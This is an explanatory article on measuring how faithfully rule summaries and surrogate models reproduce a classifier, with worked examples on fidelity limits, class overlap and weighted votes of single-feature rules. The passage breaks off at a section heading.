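# Can simple single-feature rules faithfully describe a classifier when its classes overlap?

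## What is a rule summary of a model, and what would make it faithful?

A classifier uses the measured features of a case to assign it to a class. For example, it might use a patient's age and blood pressure to predict "high risk" or "low risk". Classifiers such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees often predict well, but their criteria lie in thousands of numbers that nobody can read directly. People who use or audit such a classifier therefore describe it with short rules, such as "if blood pressure is above 140, the model predicts high risk". Sometimes the law requires them to give reasons. A lender in the United States that refuses a loan must notify the applicant of the principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that those reasons must reflect the actual basis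 of the model's decision.

When no single feature separates the classes, every single-feature rule has exceptions. Several such rules together might still reproduce the model's behavior, depending on how we combine them, but claiming that they do requires a definition of "reproduce".

### The model, its rules and its surrogate

Call the trained classifier the model, and write it *f*. Its decision function maps each input *x* to a class, usually by way of a score: the model computes a number *s*(*x*) and assigns the positive class when that number exceeds a threshold. Suppose a clinic's model computes

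*s* = (blood pressure − 140) + 2 × (age − 50)

and predicts high risk whenever *s* is above zero. A 60-year-old with a pressure of 130 scores −10 + 20 = 10, which means high risk. A 40-year-old with a pressure of 150 scores 10 − 20 = −10, which means low risk.

A single-feature rule tests one feature against a threshold or an interval and assigns a class to the cases that pass. An example is "If blood pressure is above 140, high risk", to which the 40-year-old is an exception. The rule's coverage is the share of all cases that pass its test. Its precision is the share of covered cases to which the model assigns the rule's class. Suppose the clinic's patients have pressures spread evenly from 100 to 180 and ages spread evenly from 30 to 70, with no link between the two. The rule then covers half of the patients and has a precision of 75%. Raising the threshold to 160 increases the precision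 to 87.5% but halves the coverage. Precision here measures agreement with the model, not with the patients' later health. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, lists precision as a way to express the fidelity of an individual rule.

A rule summary is a set of rules that someone offers as a description of the model. Many summaries are bare lists, with no instruction for a case that no rule covers or that two rules assign to different classes. A surrogate closes that gap. It is a simpler model *g*, fitted to the outputs of *f*, and it returns a class for every input, so one can compare it with *f* case by case. "High risk above 140, low risk otherwise" is a very small surrogate for the clinic's model. The standard measure of its success is fidelity:

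fidelity(*g*, *f*) = P(*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)), with *x* drawn from a stated distribution of inputs.

In practice, we estimate a rule summary's faithfulness as the share of held-out cases on which its output matches the model's. This share is 75% for the small surrogate.

How closely a surrogate matches a model depends on the distribution of inputs on which they are compared. Among patients over 60, the same surrogate matches the same model only 62.5% of the time, because the model assigns high risk to many older people whose pressure is below 140. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured a similar dependence around fifty inputs close to a neural network's decision boundary. For each input, Burger fitted a simple surrogate to the network's behaviour nearby, then calculated the average squared difference between their predicted probabilities, one of several alternatives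 to counting how often the predicted classes match. The difference was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.1094 in the innermost region, around the input the surrogate was meant to explain.

Test inputs can also describe people who cannot exist, and fidelity on those inputs measures how well a rule matches the model on impossible cases. When Burger generated artificial cases by adding random noise to census records, about 73% of them broke a physical constraint, such as the rule that age or capital gain cannot be negative.

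### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

Accuracy is the share of cases on which a classifier's output matches the true label *y*, or P(*f*(*x*) = *y*). Fidelity is the share of cases on which a surrogate's output matches the model's output, so a surrogate with perfect fidelity repeats every mistake the model makes. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) reports both measures. On heart-disease data, the neural network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly, and the decision tree extracted from it classified 81.8% correctly. The tree and the network agreed on 94.1% of test cases.

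Two classifiers can differ in accuracy only through cases on which they disagree, so the gap in accuracy never exceeds 1 minus the fidelity. High fidelity therefore guarantees similar accuracy, but classifiers with similar accuracy can still disagree often, because their errors can fall on different cases. In Craven and Shavlik's experiment on promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), the network was 90.6% accurate and the tree 87.6%, a gap of three points, yet they disagreed on 14.3% of the cases. With two classes, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so the network alone was right on 8.65% of the cases and the tree alone on 5.65%.

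Corbett-Clark's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Explanation from Neural Networks* (1998), gives an extreme example in which every input has a 55% probability of belonging to class 1 and a 45% probability of belonging to class 2. The best classifier always predicts class 1. An explanation that always predicts class 2 has zero fidelity to that classifier, but its accuracy is only ten percentage points lower.

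A summary can have high fidelity and still miss what made the model worth training. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted simple surrogates to neural networks that predict numerical quantities. Some surrogates tracked their network closely but lost its advantage over simpler models, and in several cases they predicted worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

Faithfulness is a stronger property than fidelity. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction, and use fidelity for the degree to which an explanation mimics the model's decisions. If the clinic's software looked up its answers in a table covering every whole-number combination of pressure and age, the scoring formula above could match every entry without being faithful, because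 the software never adds anything up. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human-provided labels as a test of faithfulness, since an explanation should work for a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) proposes simple rules for how a family of pretrained models for tabular data makes predictions, and applies several separate tests to them. A rule's accuracy must be within three percentage points of the model's, averaged over 49 datasets. The rule must also agree with the model on individual cases well beyond chance, which excludes rules that match the model's accuracy but are right on different cases. Finally,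 the agreement must persist after an intervention that preserves only the model components specified in the rule. The intervention comes closest to testing faithfulness. Researchers still dispute whether agreement in outputs alone can reveal a model's reasons.

Researchers don't use these terms consistently. Shanklin and colleagues note that some authors use "fidelity" as a synonym for faithfulness. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, call a surrogate faithful when its output matches the model's on every input in the domain of interest. That is perfect fidelity, but as the stored table shows, a surrogate can have it without being faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

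### Overlap in the true classes and in the model's classes

True classes overlap when cases with identical features have different true labels. Two 55-year-olds with a pressure of 145 look the same to the clinic, yet one may have a heart attack and the other may not. Corbett-Clark traces such overlap to the information that disappears when one reduces an object to a list of features, and to experts who put the same object in different classes. No classifier that sees only those features can remove it. If 30% of the patients with a given set of measurements fall ill, the best single prediction for all of them is "healthy", and it is wrong for 30%. Across all inputs, the highest accuracy that any classifier can reach is the average probability of the most likely class:

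maximum accuracy = E[max over *k* of P(class *k* | *x*)].

The classes that a deterministic model assigns have no such overlap in the full feature space. The function *f* returns one class for each *x*, so the inputs it labels high risk and those it labels low risk are disjoint sets, however noisy the training labels were. Overlap appears only when part of the input is hidden. At a pressure of exactly 150, the clinic's model predicts high risk for everyone older than 45 and low risk for everyone else. Someone who knows only the pressure sees a mixture of 62.5% high and 37.5% low, which disappears once they also know the age. Corbett-Clark notes that, for the true classes, projecting data onto fewer dimensions loses information and increases the overlap if that information was useful.

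The formula for fidelity does not use the true labels, so overlap between the true classes does not by itself prevent an exact copy of the model. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, built such copies for tree ensembles, classifiers in which many decision trees vote on the class. Each tree compares single features with thresholds. Together, the thresholds divide the feature space into box-shaped cells. Two inputs in the same cell give the same result on every comparison, so the ensemble must assign them the same class. A single decision tree that makes enough of these comparisons can reproduce the ensemble on every possible input, and their algorithm finds the smallest tree that does.

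The obstacle is size, because the number of cells is the product, over all features, of the number of thresholds plus one. Ten features with nine thresholds each give ten billion cells. Vidal and colleagues proved that finding the smallest exact tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance, but their method found provably optimal trees for many datasets of practical interest.

Where the true classes are nearly balanced, disagreeing with the model barely lowers a rule's accuracy, as in Corbett-Clark's example with 55% and 45%. Label noise therefore indirectly makes accuracy least useful for detecting a poor copy in the regions where the true classes overlap most.

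### Rule extraction in the 1990s

Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991) presented a method for converting neural networks into rules of the form "if *N* of these *M* conditions hold". The method groups the connections into a unit of the network by similar weight, gives each group its average weight, drops the groups that never affect the outcome and readjusts the unit's threshold. In the paper's worked example, the connections from inputs A, C and F remain, each with weight 6.1, and the threshold is 10.9. One active input contributes 6.1, which is below the threshold, and two contribute 12.2, which is above it, so the unit becomes the rule "if 2 of A, C and F, then Z".

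Towell and Shavlik judged their rules by accuracy on unseen DNA sequences, where the rules were at least as accurate as the networks. They suspected that extraction had removed some of the networks' overfitting to quirks of the training data. Higher accuracy is useful if the rules will serve as a new classifier, but it also shows that they don't describe the old one exactly, because they must classify some sequences differently.

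Alexander and Mozer's *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* simplified the procedure in 1994 by matching each unit's weights to the nearest of a set of templates, one for each candidate rule. A typical set of rules for breast-cancer data classifies a tumour as malignant if at least four of eight conditions hold, such as "thickness above 3" or "nuclei above 3", and at least three of another six also hold. Each condition tests a single feature, and counting the conditions amounts to an equally weighted vote. The network classified 95.8% of the test cases correctly and the rules 95.2%. Alexander and Mozer concluded that the rules captured a significant portion of the network's computation, but these accuracies are compatible with any fidelity between 91.0% and 99.4%.

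Craven and Shavlik explicitly designed their program, TREPAN, for fidelity. It generates new cases, obtains the network's class for each and grows a decision tree from the results. It always expands the node with the greatest potential to raise fidelity, computed as the share of cases that reach the node times the share of those on which the tree and network disagree. Similar surrogates are still in use. In an example in *ReasonX* (2026), a tree three levels deep agrees with a boosted tree ensemble on 92.1% of held-out cases, while the ensemble's own accuracy is 85.1%.

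Corbett-Clark reviewed the first decade of this work and was dissatisfied with most of it. Few methods guaranteed any fixed relationship between the rules and the network, so Corbett-Clark regarded them as new learning algorithms based on a network, not explanations of it. Most extracted rules were also axis-aligned, meaning that each rule bounded each feature separately and so described a box with sides parallel to the axes. Corbett-Clark called such rules "intrinsically poor" at describing the boundaries that networks produce, which may slant in any direction. For example, if a slanted plane cuts off a corner of a space of *d* features, the largest box that fits inside the corner fills a fraction *d*!/*d*^*d* of it, which is one half for two features, 9.4% for four and 0.036% for ten. Sebastian Thrun had met the same difficulty in an earlier experiment, which Corbett-Clark cites. Thrun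 extracted rules with guaranteed agreement from a network that evaluated the position of a robot arm. Ten rules covered 30.2% of the space within the arm's reach, and 10,000 rules covered 84.4%.

This argument applies to boxes that must each be right on their own. Corbett-Clark's remedy was a rule that adds up a case's weighted distances from a typical example on each feature and applies if the sum is at most one. Its region has slanted sides and can fill the whole corner. In a two-feature demonstration, four such rules covered about 94% of the cases without crossing the classifier's boundary, compared with about 64% for four boxes. Both kinds of rule start with each feature separately, but a box requires every feature to pass its own test, while the slanted rule lets a small distance on one feature make up for a large distance on another.

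## How much can single-feature rules tell when the classes overlap?

The number of exceptions to a single-feature rule depends on how much the model's classes overlap on that feature. Statisticians developed several measures of this overlap for true classes, but the same formulas apply to the classes a model assigns.

### Overlap on one feature

Shah, Marchand and Corbeil (2010), in *Feature Selection with Conjunctions of Decision Stumps and Learning from Microarray Data*, define a threshold rule by three choices: a feature, a threshold *t* and a direction, which determines the side of the threshold that gets class 1. Once we fix the feature and the direction, only the threshold can move. If class 1 tends to have the higher values, raising the threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses. The total error is

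error(*t*) = π₀ × P(*x* > *t* | class 0) + π₁ × P(*x* ≤ *t* | class 1),

where π₀ and π₁ are the shares of the two classes. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, take the smallest value of this sum over all thresholds as a classifier's error rate. When the classes are the model's own, one minus that value is the fidelity of the best threshold rule on the feature.

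The area under the curve (AUC) measures the overlap without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn case of class 1 has a higher value than a randomly drawn case of class 0, so it equals 1 when the classes don't overlap and 0.5 when the feature ranks them no better than chance. The curve plots the share of class 1 that a rule catches against the share of class 0 that it wrongly includes, for every possible threshold. A single rule is one point on that curve, so the AUC measures how well the feature separates the classes but not how well any particular rule does.

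Hand and Anagnostopoulos show that the AUC implicitly averages over different assumptions about how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm, and that these assumptions change from one classifier to the next. They should be the same for every classifier, because the relative seriousness of the two errors depends on the problem. A rule summary states its thresholds, so agreement at those thresholds is a more direct measure than the AUC.

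Fisher's discriminant ratio compares the distance between the class means with the spread inside each class:

ratio = (μ₁ − μ₀)² / (σ₁² + σ₀²),

where μ is a class's mean on the feature and σ its standard deviation. If both classes follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the ratio determines the AUC exactly: AUC = Φ(√ratio), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean. A ratio of 0.5 gives an AUC of 0.76, and a ratio of 4.5 gives 0.98.

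For other distributions, Fisher's ratio and the AUC can both greatly understate how well a feature predicts the model's output. For example, suppose a model assigns class 1 to values between 0.25 and 0.75 and class 0 to everything else, with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1. The class means coincide, so Fisher's ratio is zero, and the AUC is 0.5. The best single threshold agrees with the model on 75% of cases, and the interval rule "between 0.25 and 0.75, class 1" agrees on all of them. A low AUC therefore doesn't rule out an accurate single-feature rule, unless the model's output only rises or only falls as the feature increases.

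### The best feature and all features together

Ho and Basu brought several such measures together in *Complexity Measures of Supervised Classification Problems* (2002) to describe how hard a dataset is to classify. F1 is the highest Fisher ratio of any feature. F2 divides the range of values that both classes share on each feature by the feature's full range, then multiplies the results across features. Lorena, Garcia and colleagues point out in *How Complex is your classification problem?* (2018) that this product shrinks as features are added. If the classes overlap on 80% of the range of each of ten features, F2 is only 0.11.

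Feature efficiency is closer to what a single-feature rule can do. For each feature, it is the share of cases outside the range of values where both classes occur, which a threshold can classify without error. F3 is the largest share for any one feature. Orriols-Puig and colleagues added a collective version, F4, in 2010. It removes the cases that the best feature separates, then repeats the process with the remaining features and cases until either runs out.

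Lorena and colleagues give an example with 30 cases and two features. On the better feature, 14 cases lie in the range where the classes overlap, so that feature alone separates 16 of the 30, or 53%. The other feature alone leaves 25 cases in its overlapping range, but it separates ten of the 14 cases that the first feature leaves over, so the two together separate 26 of the 30, or 87%. Papers differ in which share they report. *Revisiting Data Complexity Metrics Based on Morphology for Overlap and Imbalance* (2020) reports the share of cases separated, as here, while Lorena and colleagues report the share left over, which is 14/30 after the first feature and 4/30 after both.

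The F4 procedure amounts to a list of rules applied in order. It tests the first feature and, if the value falls in the range the classes share, goes on to the next. This is only one way to combine rules, so a low F4 doesn't mean other combinations would also fail. The measure is also fragile, because one outlier in a feature can stretch the shared range over most of the data.

Ho (2003) points out in *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems* that F3 also considers only boundaries perpendicular to a feature's axis, so it can fall below 1 even when a slanted plane separates the classes perfectly. Such planes are common in practice. Ho drew 844 two-class problems from 14 public datasets, and in 452 of them some weighted sum of the features separated the training cases completely. Some of those training sets had as few as two cases, and a plane can separate a few points by luck when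 there are many features. Even so, poor separation by each feature alone is weak evidence that the features would separate the classes poorly in combination.

### Nine weak features

A constructed example with two equally common classes and nine features shows the size of the gain. Within each class, the features are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. Each feature has a mean of −0.5 in class 0 and +0.5 in class 1, so on any single feature the class means are one standard deviation apart and the classes overlap heavily.

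The best threshold on any one feature is zero, which classifies Φ(0.5) = 69% of cases correctly. Each feature has a Fisher's ratio of 0.5 and an AUC of 0.76. F1 is the highest Fisher's ratio of any single feature, so it stays at 0.5 however many such features we add.

The average of the nine features does much better, because averaging *n* independent measurements divides their standard deviation by √*n* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003, *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*). The class means of the average are still one unit apart, but its standard deviation is 1/3, so the means are three standard deviations apart. A threshold at zero classifies Φ(1.5) = 93% of cases correctly, and the AUC rises to 0.98. Under these assumptions, no classifier of any kind does better than this linear model.

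Rules don't have access to the average, because each one reduces its feature to a yes or a no. Suppose that nine rules, "if the feature is above zero, class 1, otherwise class 0", take a majority vote. Each is right with probability 0.69, independently of the others once the class is given, and the vote is right when at least five of them are:

Σ from *j* = 5 to 9 of C(9, *j*) × 0.69*ʲ* × 0.31⁹⁻*ʲ* ≈ 0.89,

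where C(9, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* rules from nine. The vote thus recovers 20 of the 24 percentage points that separate one threshold from the linear model. It misses the last four because a value of 0.1 and a value of 2.5 count the same.

Those figures measure accuracy against the true classes. We can also calculate fidelity if the linear model is itself the model to be explained, so that *f* = 1 whenever the nine features sum to more than zero. Each rule alone describes the model poorly, agreeing with *f* on 70% of cases, but a majority vote of the nine rules describes it fairly well, agreeing on about 92%.

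Much of this gain depends on the features being independent within each class. If every pair has a within-class correlation of 0.1, the best linear model's accuracy falls from 93% to 87%. At a correlation of 0.5 it falls to 75%, only six points better than with a single feature, and at a correlation of 1 the other eight features add nothing. Nine rules about closely related measurements, such as blood-pressure readings taken in one visit, may therefore provide little more information than one rule.

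Negative correlation has the opposite effect. In *Mutual Information, Synergy and Some Curious Phenomena for Simple Channels*, Kontoyiannis and Lucena compare independent and correlated noisy copies of a signal and find that the correlated copies are often more informative. In the present example, adding two features with a within-class correlation of −0.8 gives 94% accuracy because their errors largely cancel. But two rules with thresholds at zero don't benefit from the correlation. If both features fall on the same side of zero, the second rule gives the same answer as the first. If they fall on opposite sides, the two classes are equally likely and we can only guess. The two rules together are therefore right 69% of the time, the same as one rule alone, whatever the correlation.

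### Why individual scores do not identify the best set

Scoring each rule by itself and keeping the best ones can discard features that are useful in combination. Guyon and Elisseeff give an example in which a feature has the same distribution in each class, so it is useless alone. It still improves the separation when used with another feature, because it is correlated with that feature's noise. Suppose the classes lie one standard deviation apart on *x*₁ and coincide on *x*₂, and the two features have a correlation of 0.8 within each class. Subtracting 0.8 × *x*₂ from *x*₁ leaves the class means one unit apart but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.6, which raises accuracy from 69% to 80%. Guyon and Elisseeff also describe the exclusive-or pattern, in which two features that are each useless alone determine the class together.

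Such cases can arise even when the features are independent once the class is known. *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best* (Cover, 1974) proves this with an example of two yes-or-no measurements. One is better alone, but two independent repetitions of the worse one classify better than every pair that includes the better one.

Tests that behave this way are easy to construct. Suppose two classes are equally common and test A is right 80% of the time for either class. Test B is positive for half of class 1 and never for class 0, so it is right 75% of the time. Running A twice still gives 80%, because two conflicting results leave the classes equally likely. Using A and B together gives 85%. Running B twice gives 87.5%, because a single positive result is enough to identify class 1 and the second run is another chance to get one. Cover also cites an example by Toussaint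 with three yes-or-no measurements, in which the two that are worst individually form the best pair.

These reversals have no general pattern that a selection method could exploit. Adding a measurement can never raise the lowest achievable error, since a classifier can ignore it. Cover and Van Campenhout (1977), in *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem*, showed that any ranking of measurement subsets by lowest achievable error that respects this constraint occurs for some pair of normal distributions. Peña and Nilsson, in *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*, proved the same for features with any finite number of values, which includes rules, since a rule's answer has two values. To be certain of finding the best set of ten rules among 50 candidates, one would have to compare about ten billion sets.

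A quick search comes with a guarantee in one special case, when some conjunction of *r* tests ("if this and this and this, class 1") classifies all *m* training examples correctly. Shah and colleagues cite a result by Haussler that a greedy method, which adds one test at a time, will then find a conjunction of at most *r* ln *m* tests that also classifies them all correctly. For three tests and 1,000 examples, that is at most 20 tests. The guarantee requires a perfect conjunction, so it doesn't extend to models whose positive class isn't a box.

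### The limit for any set of rules

Scores for individual rules thus say little about what a set of rules can do, but there is an exact limit for the set as a whole. Like the thresholds of a tree ensemble, the rules divide the input space into cells within which no rule's answer changes, so any combination of them, however elaborate, must assign one class to each whole cell. Within a cell, the combination agrees with the model most often if it predicts the class that the model assigns most often there. Summing over cells gives the limit:

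maximum fidelity = Σ over cells *C* of P(*C*) × max over *k* of P(*f*(*x*) = *k* | *x* in *C*).

This has the same form as the maximum accuracy when the true classes overlap, with *f*(*x*) in place of the true class and the rules' outputs in place of the features. Peña and Nilsson use the true-class version for discrete features.

The formula divides a surrogate's disagreement with the model into two parts. Information loss is one minus the maximum fidelity. It arises because some cells contain inputs that the model treats differently, and no method of combining the rules can remove it. Combination loss is the maximum fidelity minus the fidelity that a weighted vote of the rules achieves. It arises because a vote may be unable to give every cell its commonest class. For a weighted vote,

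1 − fidelity = information loss + combination loss.

The distinction matters in practice because more rules or better thresholds can reduce information loss, but reducing combination loss requires a different way of joining the existing rules.

In the nine-feature example, the nine rules create 2⁹ = 512 cells. By symmetry, the class the linear model predicts most often in each cell is the one with more of the nine votes. No other way of combining the nine yes-or-no answers, including a neural network trained on them, can therefore agree with the linear model more often than the majority vote does. The combination loss is zero, and the whole 8% disagreement is information loss.

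Adding a rule splits some cells in two. This never lowers the limit, and raises it only if the most common class differs between the two parts of at least one split cell. If the most common class is the same in both parts, the new rule changes the probabilities but not the predictions. Peña and Nilsson give an example with a single yes-or-no feature. The probability of class 0 is zero for one value and one third for the other, so the feature is informative about the class, but the best prediction is class 1 either way. A rule can therefore be statistically associated with the model's output without increasing a summary's fidelity.

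The limit applies to the rules as a set, unlike scores that add up the errors of individual rules. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017) measures a rule set's disagreement with the model by counting the cases each rule covers but the model classifies differently, then summing these counts over the rules. A case covered by two rules can be counted twice, and a rule's error counts even when other rules would outvote it. The total can therefore be large even if the rules, combined in the best way, match the model very well.

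Some surrogates avoid having to combine rules by making them mutually exclusive. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026), each rule is a box that bounds a few features, and boxes defined on the same features never overlap. The method selects the features relevant to a prediction and consults only the boxes defined on those features, so a case falls into at most one of them. If each box is labeled with the class the model predicts most often for the cases assigned to it, the remaining mismatches with the model come from boxes where the model predicts more than one class and from cases that no box covers.

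The limit is easy to overestimate from a small sample. Twenty features with one threshold each produce more than a million cells, so in a sample of 1,000 cases, most occupied cells will contain a single case. The most common class in such a cell is always the class of its only case, so the estimated limit will be close to 100% even if the rules are worthless. To avoid this, one can determine the most common class of each cell on one sample and measure the agreement on another. Like fidelity, the limit depends on the distribution of inputs.

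### The sum model

The simplest clear example of information loss is a model with two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1. This model, which we can call the sum model, assigns class 1 when *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1 and class 0 otherwise. Its boundary is the diagonal of the unit square from top left to bottom right, so each class occupies half of the square.

Both classes occur over the entire range of each feature, so no threshold on a single feature separates any part of the square without error. F3 and F4, measured as the share of cases separated, are therefore both zero, their worst possible value, even though the model is a plain sum and a slanted line separates its classes perfectly. The AUC of *x*₁ is more informative. Class 1 becomes steadily more common as *x*₁ increases, and the AUC is 5/6, the probability that a random case of class 1 has a higher *x*₁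 than a random case of class 0.

A rule that assigns class 1 when *x*₁ is above a threshold *t* agrees with the model on a share ½ + *t* − *t*² of cases. This is largest at *t* = 0.5, where it equals 75%. The obvious next step is to add the matching rule on the other feature, "if *x*₂ is above 0.5, class 1". The two rules divide the square into four quarters. When both features are above 0.5, their sum always exceeds 1, and when both are below, it never does. In each of the two remaining quarters, the diagonal runs from corner to corner and the model assigns half of the inputs to each class. The limit is therefore

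¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × ½ + ¼ × ½ = 75%.

The extra rule has added nothing, and neither a decision tree nor a neural network over the two answers could change that.

This example also shows that a sensible procedure for shortening a rule summary can fail. Peña and Nilsson prove that, under mild assumptions, one can find the smallest set of features with the lowest possible error by testing each feature separately and discarding every one whose removal leaves that error unchanged. One assumption is that no combination of values leaves two classes tied for most common. The mixed quarters violate it because their classes are exactly tied. Removing either rule alone leaves the limit on fidelity at 75%, so the procedure would discard both, which lowers the limit to 50%.

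More thresholds do help. Divide each feature into *m* equal bins, which takes *m* − 1 thresholds per feature and creates *m*² square cells. The diagonal passes through *m* of these cells and halves each one, while the model assigns a single class throughout every other cell. Each cell has an area of 1/*m*², so the information loss is *m* × (1/*m*²) × ½ = 1/(2*m*), and the limit is

maximum fidelity = 1 − 1/(2*m*).

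A fidelity of 95% thus takes ten bins per feature, or 18 thresholds in all.

A plain vote reaches this limit for every number of bins, so the combination loss is zero. With ten bins, the rules are "if *x*₁ is above 0.1, class 1", "if *x*₁ is above 0.2, class 1" and so on up to 0.9, and the same for *x*₂. An input satisfies one rule for each threshold below its value of *x*₁ or *x*₂, so counting the satisfied rules is a coarse way of adding *x*₁ and *x*₂. Inputs in cells wholly above the diagonal satisfy at least ten of the 18 rules, and those in cells wholly below it satisfy at most eight. Inputs in cells on the diagonal satisfy exactly nine, and whichever class we assign to this tie is wrong for half of each cell.

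The rules in this vote are individually no better than before. The formula for a single threshold gives 75% agreement with the model at 0.5 but only 59% at 0.1 or 0.9. Someone who ranked the rules by their individual agreement would keep those near 0.5 and discard the ones that let the vote follow the diagonal into the corners.

Equal bins with matching thresholds are also wasteful because pairs of thresholds, such as *x*₁ = 0.3 and *x*₂ = 0.7, cross the diagonal at the same point. The 18 thresholds therefore cross it at only nine points. Staggering them would make each one cross at a different point. With two rules, moving both thresholds from 0.5 to 2/3 and predicting class 1 when either feature exceeds its threshold raises fidelity from 75% to 83%.

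We can work out the best possible result for any number of thresholds. With *n* thresholds, the diagonal is cut into at most *n* + 1 pieces, each in a different cell. A piece that spans a distance *w* on the *x*₁ axis is the diagonal of a square of side *w* inside its cell, and half of that square belongs to each class. Whichever class we assign to the cell, an area of at least *w*²/2 is misclassified. The distances add up to 1, so the total error is smallest when they are all equal, at 1/(2(*n* + 1)). The best possible accuracy with nine thresholds is therefore 95%, and a majority vote of nine rules reaches it with thresholds at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on *x*₁ and at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on *x*₂.

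| Equal bins per feature | Thresholds in total, at matching positions | Maximum fidelity | Fewest thresholds that reach it when staggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 75% | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 90% | 4 |
| 10 | 18 | 95% | 9 |
| 50 | 98 | 99% | 49 |

With either arrangement, halving the remaining error takes about twice as many thresholds, so a summary of the sum model that is short enough to read at a glance will be noticeably wrong. A more powerful way of combining the rules doesn't help, because the vote already gives every cell its most common class. In the exclusive-or model, by contrast, two thresholds leave no information loss, and all of a weighted vote's error is combination loss.

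## When can a weighted vote of single-feature rules reproduce the model?

In a weighted vote, each rule that applies to a case adds its weight to a total, and the vote predicts class 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. Rules for class 0 have negative weights. The vote has no combination loss if it predicts the most common class in every cell. Whether any weights can do that depends on how the model combines its features.

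### Votes as sums of step functions

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, use a short points table to predict whether a defendant released before trial will fail to appear in court:

| Age | Points | Earlier failures to appear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or older | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

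Under one policy they consider, the court releases everyone who scores below 10.5.

The table is a weighted vote of eight single-feature rules. The age rules "below 51", "below 31", "below 26" and "below 21" add 2 points each, so a 20-year-old satisfies all four and gets 8 points. "At least one earlier failure" adds 6 points, "at least two" adds 2 more, and "at least three" and "at least four" add 1 each.

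Every vote of single-feature rules has this form. If we collect the rules that test the same feature, the total becomes

*S*(*x*) = *g*₁(*x*₁) + *g*₂(*x*₂) + … + *g*_*d*(*x*_*d*),

where each *g* is a step function. It stays level between thresholds, and at each threshold it jumps by the weight of the rule there. Conversely, we can build any step function from threshold rules by placing one at each jump. An interval rule makes two jumps, one at each end. Many small steps can follow a smooth curve closely, so a vote with enough rules can approximate any model whose score is a sum of continuous functions of single features. The clinic's model and the sum model are both of this kind.

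A weighted vote can also reproduce some models that don't add their features. Suppose a model predicts obesity when weight in kilograms, divided by the square of height in metres, exceeds 30. Taking logarithms turns this test into ln(weight) − 2 ln(height) > ln 30, which is a sum with one term per feature. The vote only has to reproduce the class, so we can transform the model's score in any way that keeps the same cases above the threshold.

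The score of a weighted vote contains no interaction between features. In the points table, a first failure to appear adds 6 points at every age. The decisions can still contain an interaction, because the court applies the threshold after adding the points. A first failure to appear raises a 20-year-old's score from 8 to 14, which is above the threshold. It raises a 40-year-old's score from 2 to 8, and the court releases the 40-year-old either way.

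What a vote cannot express is a reversal. Take two values *a* and *b* of one feature and two values *c* and *d* of another, and hold everything else constant. For any sum of separate functions,

*S*(*a*, *c*) + *S*(*b*, *d*) = *S*(*a*, *d*) + *S*(*b*, *c*).

If the model assigns class 1 to both inputs on the left and class 0 to both on the right, a matching vote would need the left side to be larger than the right, which is impossible. This happens when changing the first feature from *a* to *b* switches the class one way at *c* and the opposite way at *d*.

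### The best weights for independent rules

There is one situation in which we can write down the best weights directly. Suppose that, within each of the model's classes, the rules' answers are independent of one another. Let *a*ⱼ be the answer of rule *j* for some case. The probability of a whole set of answers, given the class, is then the product of the individual probabilities. The best prediction is class 1 if the answers are more probable under class 1 than under class 0, after allowing for the shares π₁ and π₀ of the two classes. The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and its logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the best prediction is class 1 when

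ln(π₁/π₀) + Σ over *j* of ln[P(*a*ⱼ | class 1) / P(*a*ⱼ | class 0)] > 0.

Each term depends on one rule's answer, so the sum is a weighted vote and its combination loss is zero. If a rule is right with probability *p* in both classes, its term is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) when it predicts class 1 and minus that amount when it predicts class 0. Shapley and Grofman derived the same weights in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* for people voting independently between two options that are equally likely to be correct.

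The choice of weights can determine whether the vote agrees with the model more often than its best rule does. Suppose one rule agrees with the model on 90% of cases and three others agree on 70%. An equal vote with random tie-breaking agrees on only 85%. The logarithmic weights are 2.20 for the first rule and 0.85 for each of the others, so the weaker rules outvote the first only when all three disagree with it, and the vote agrees with the model on 91% of cases.

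The same weights can fail when the rules are not independent. If the three weaker rules are copies of one another, their combined weight of 2.54 always outvotes the stronger rule, and the vote's agreement with the model falls to 70%. Several thresholds on one feature are near-copies, so a summary should not weight its rules by their individual agreement with the model.

Features are also rarely independent within the model's classes, even when they are independent overall. In the sum model, for example, a class 1 input with a low *x*₁ must have a high *x*₂. A vote still has no combination loss for this model, so independence within classes is sufficient for a vote to succeed but not necessary.

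### The exact condition on a finite sample

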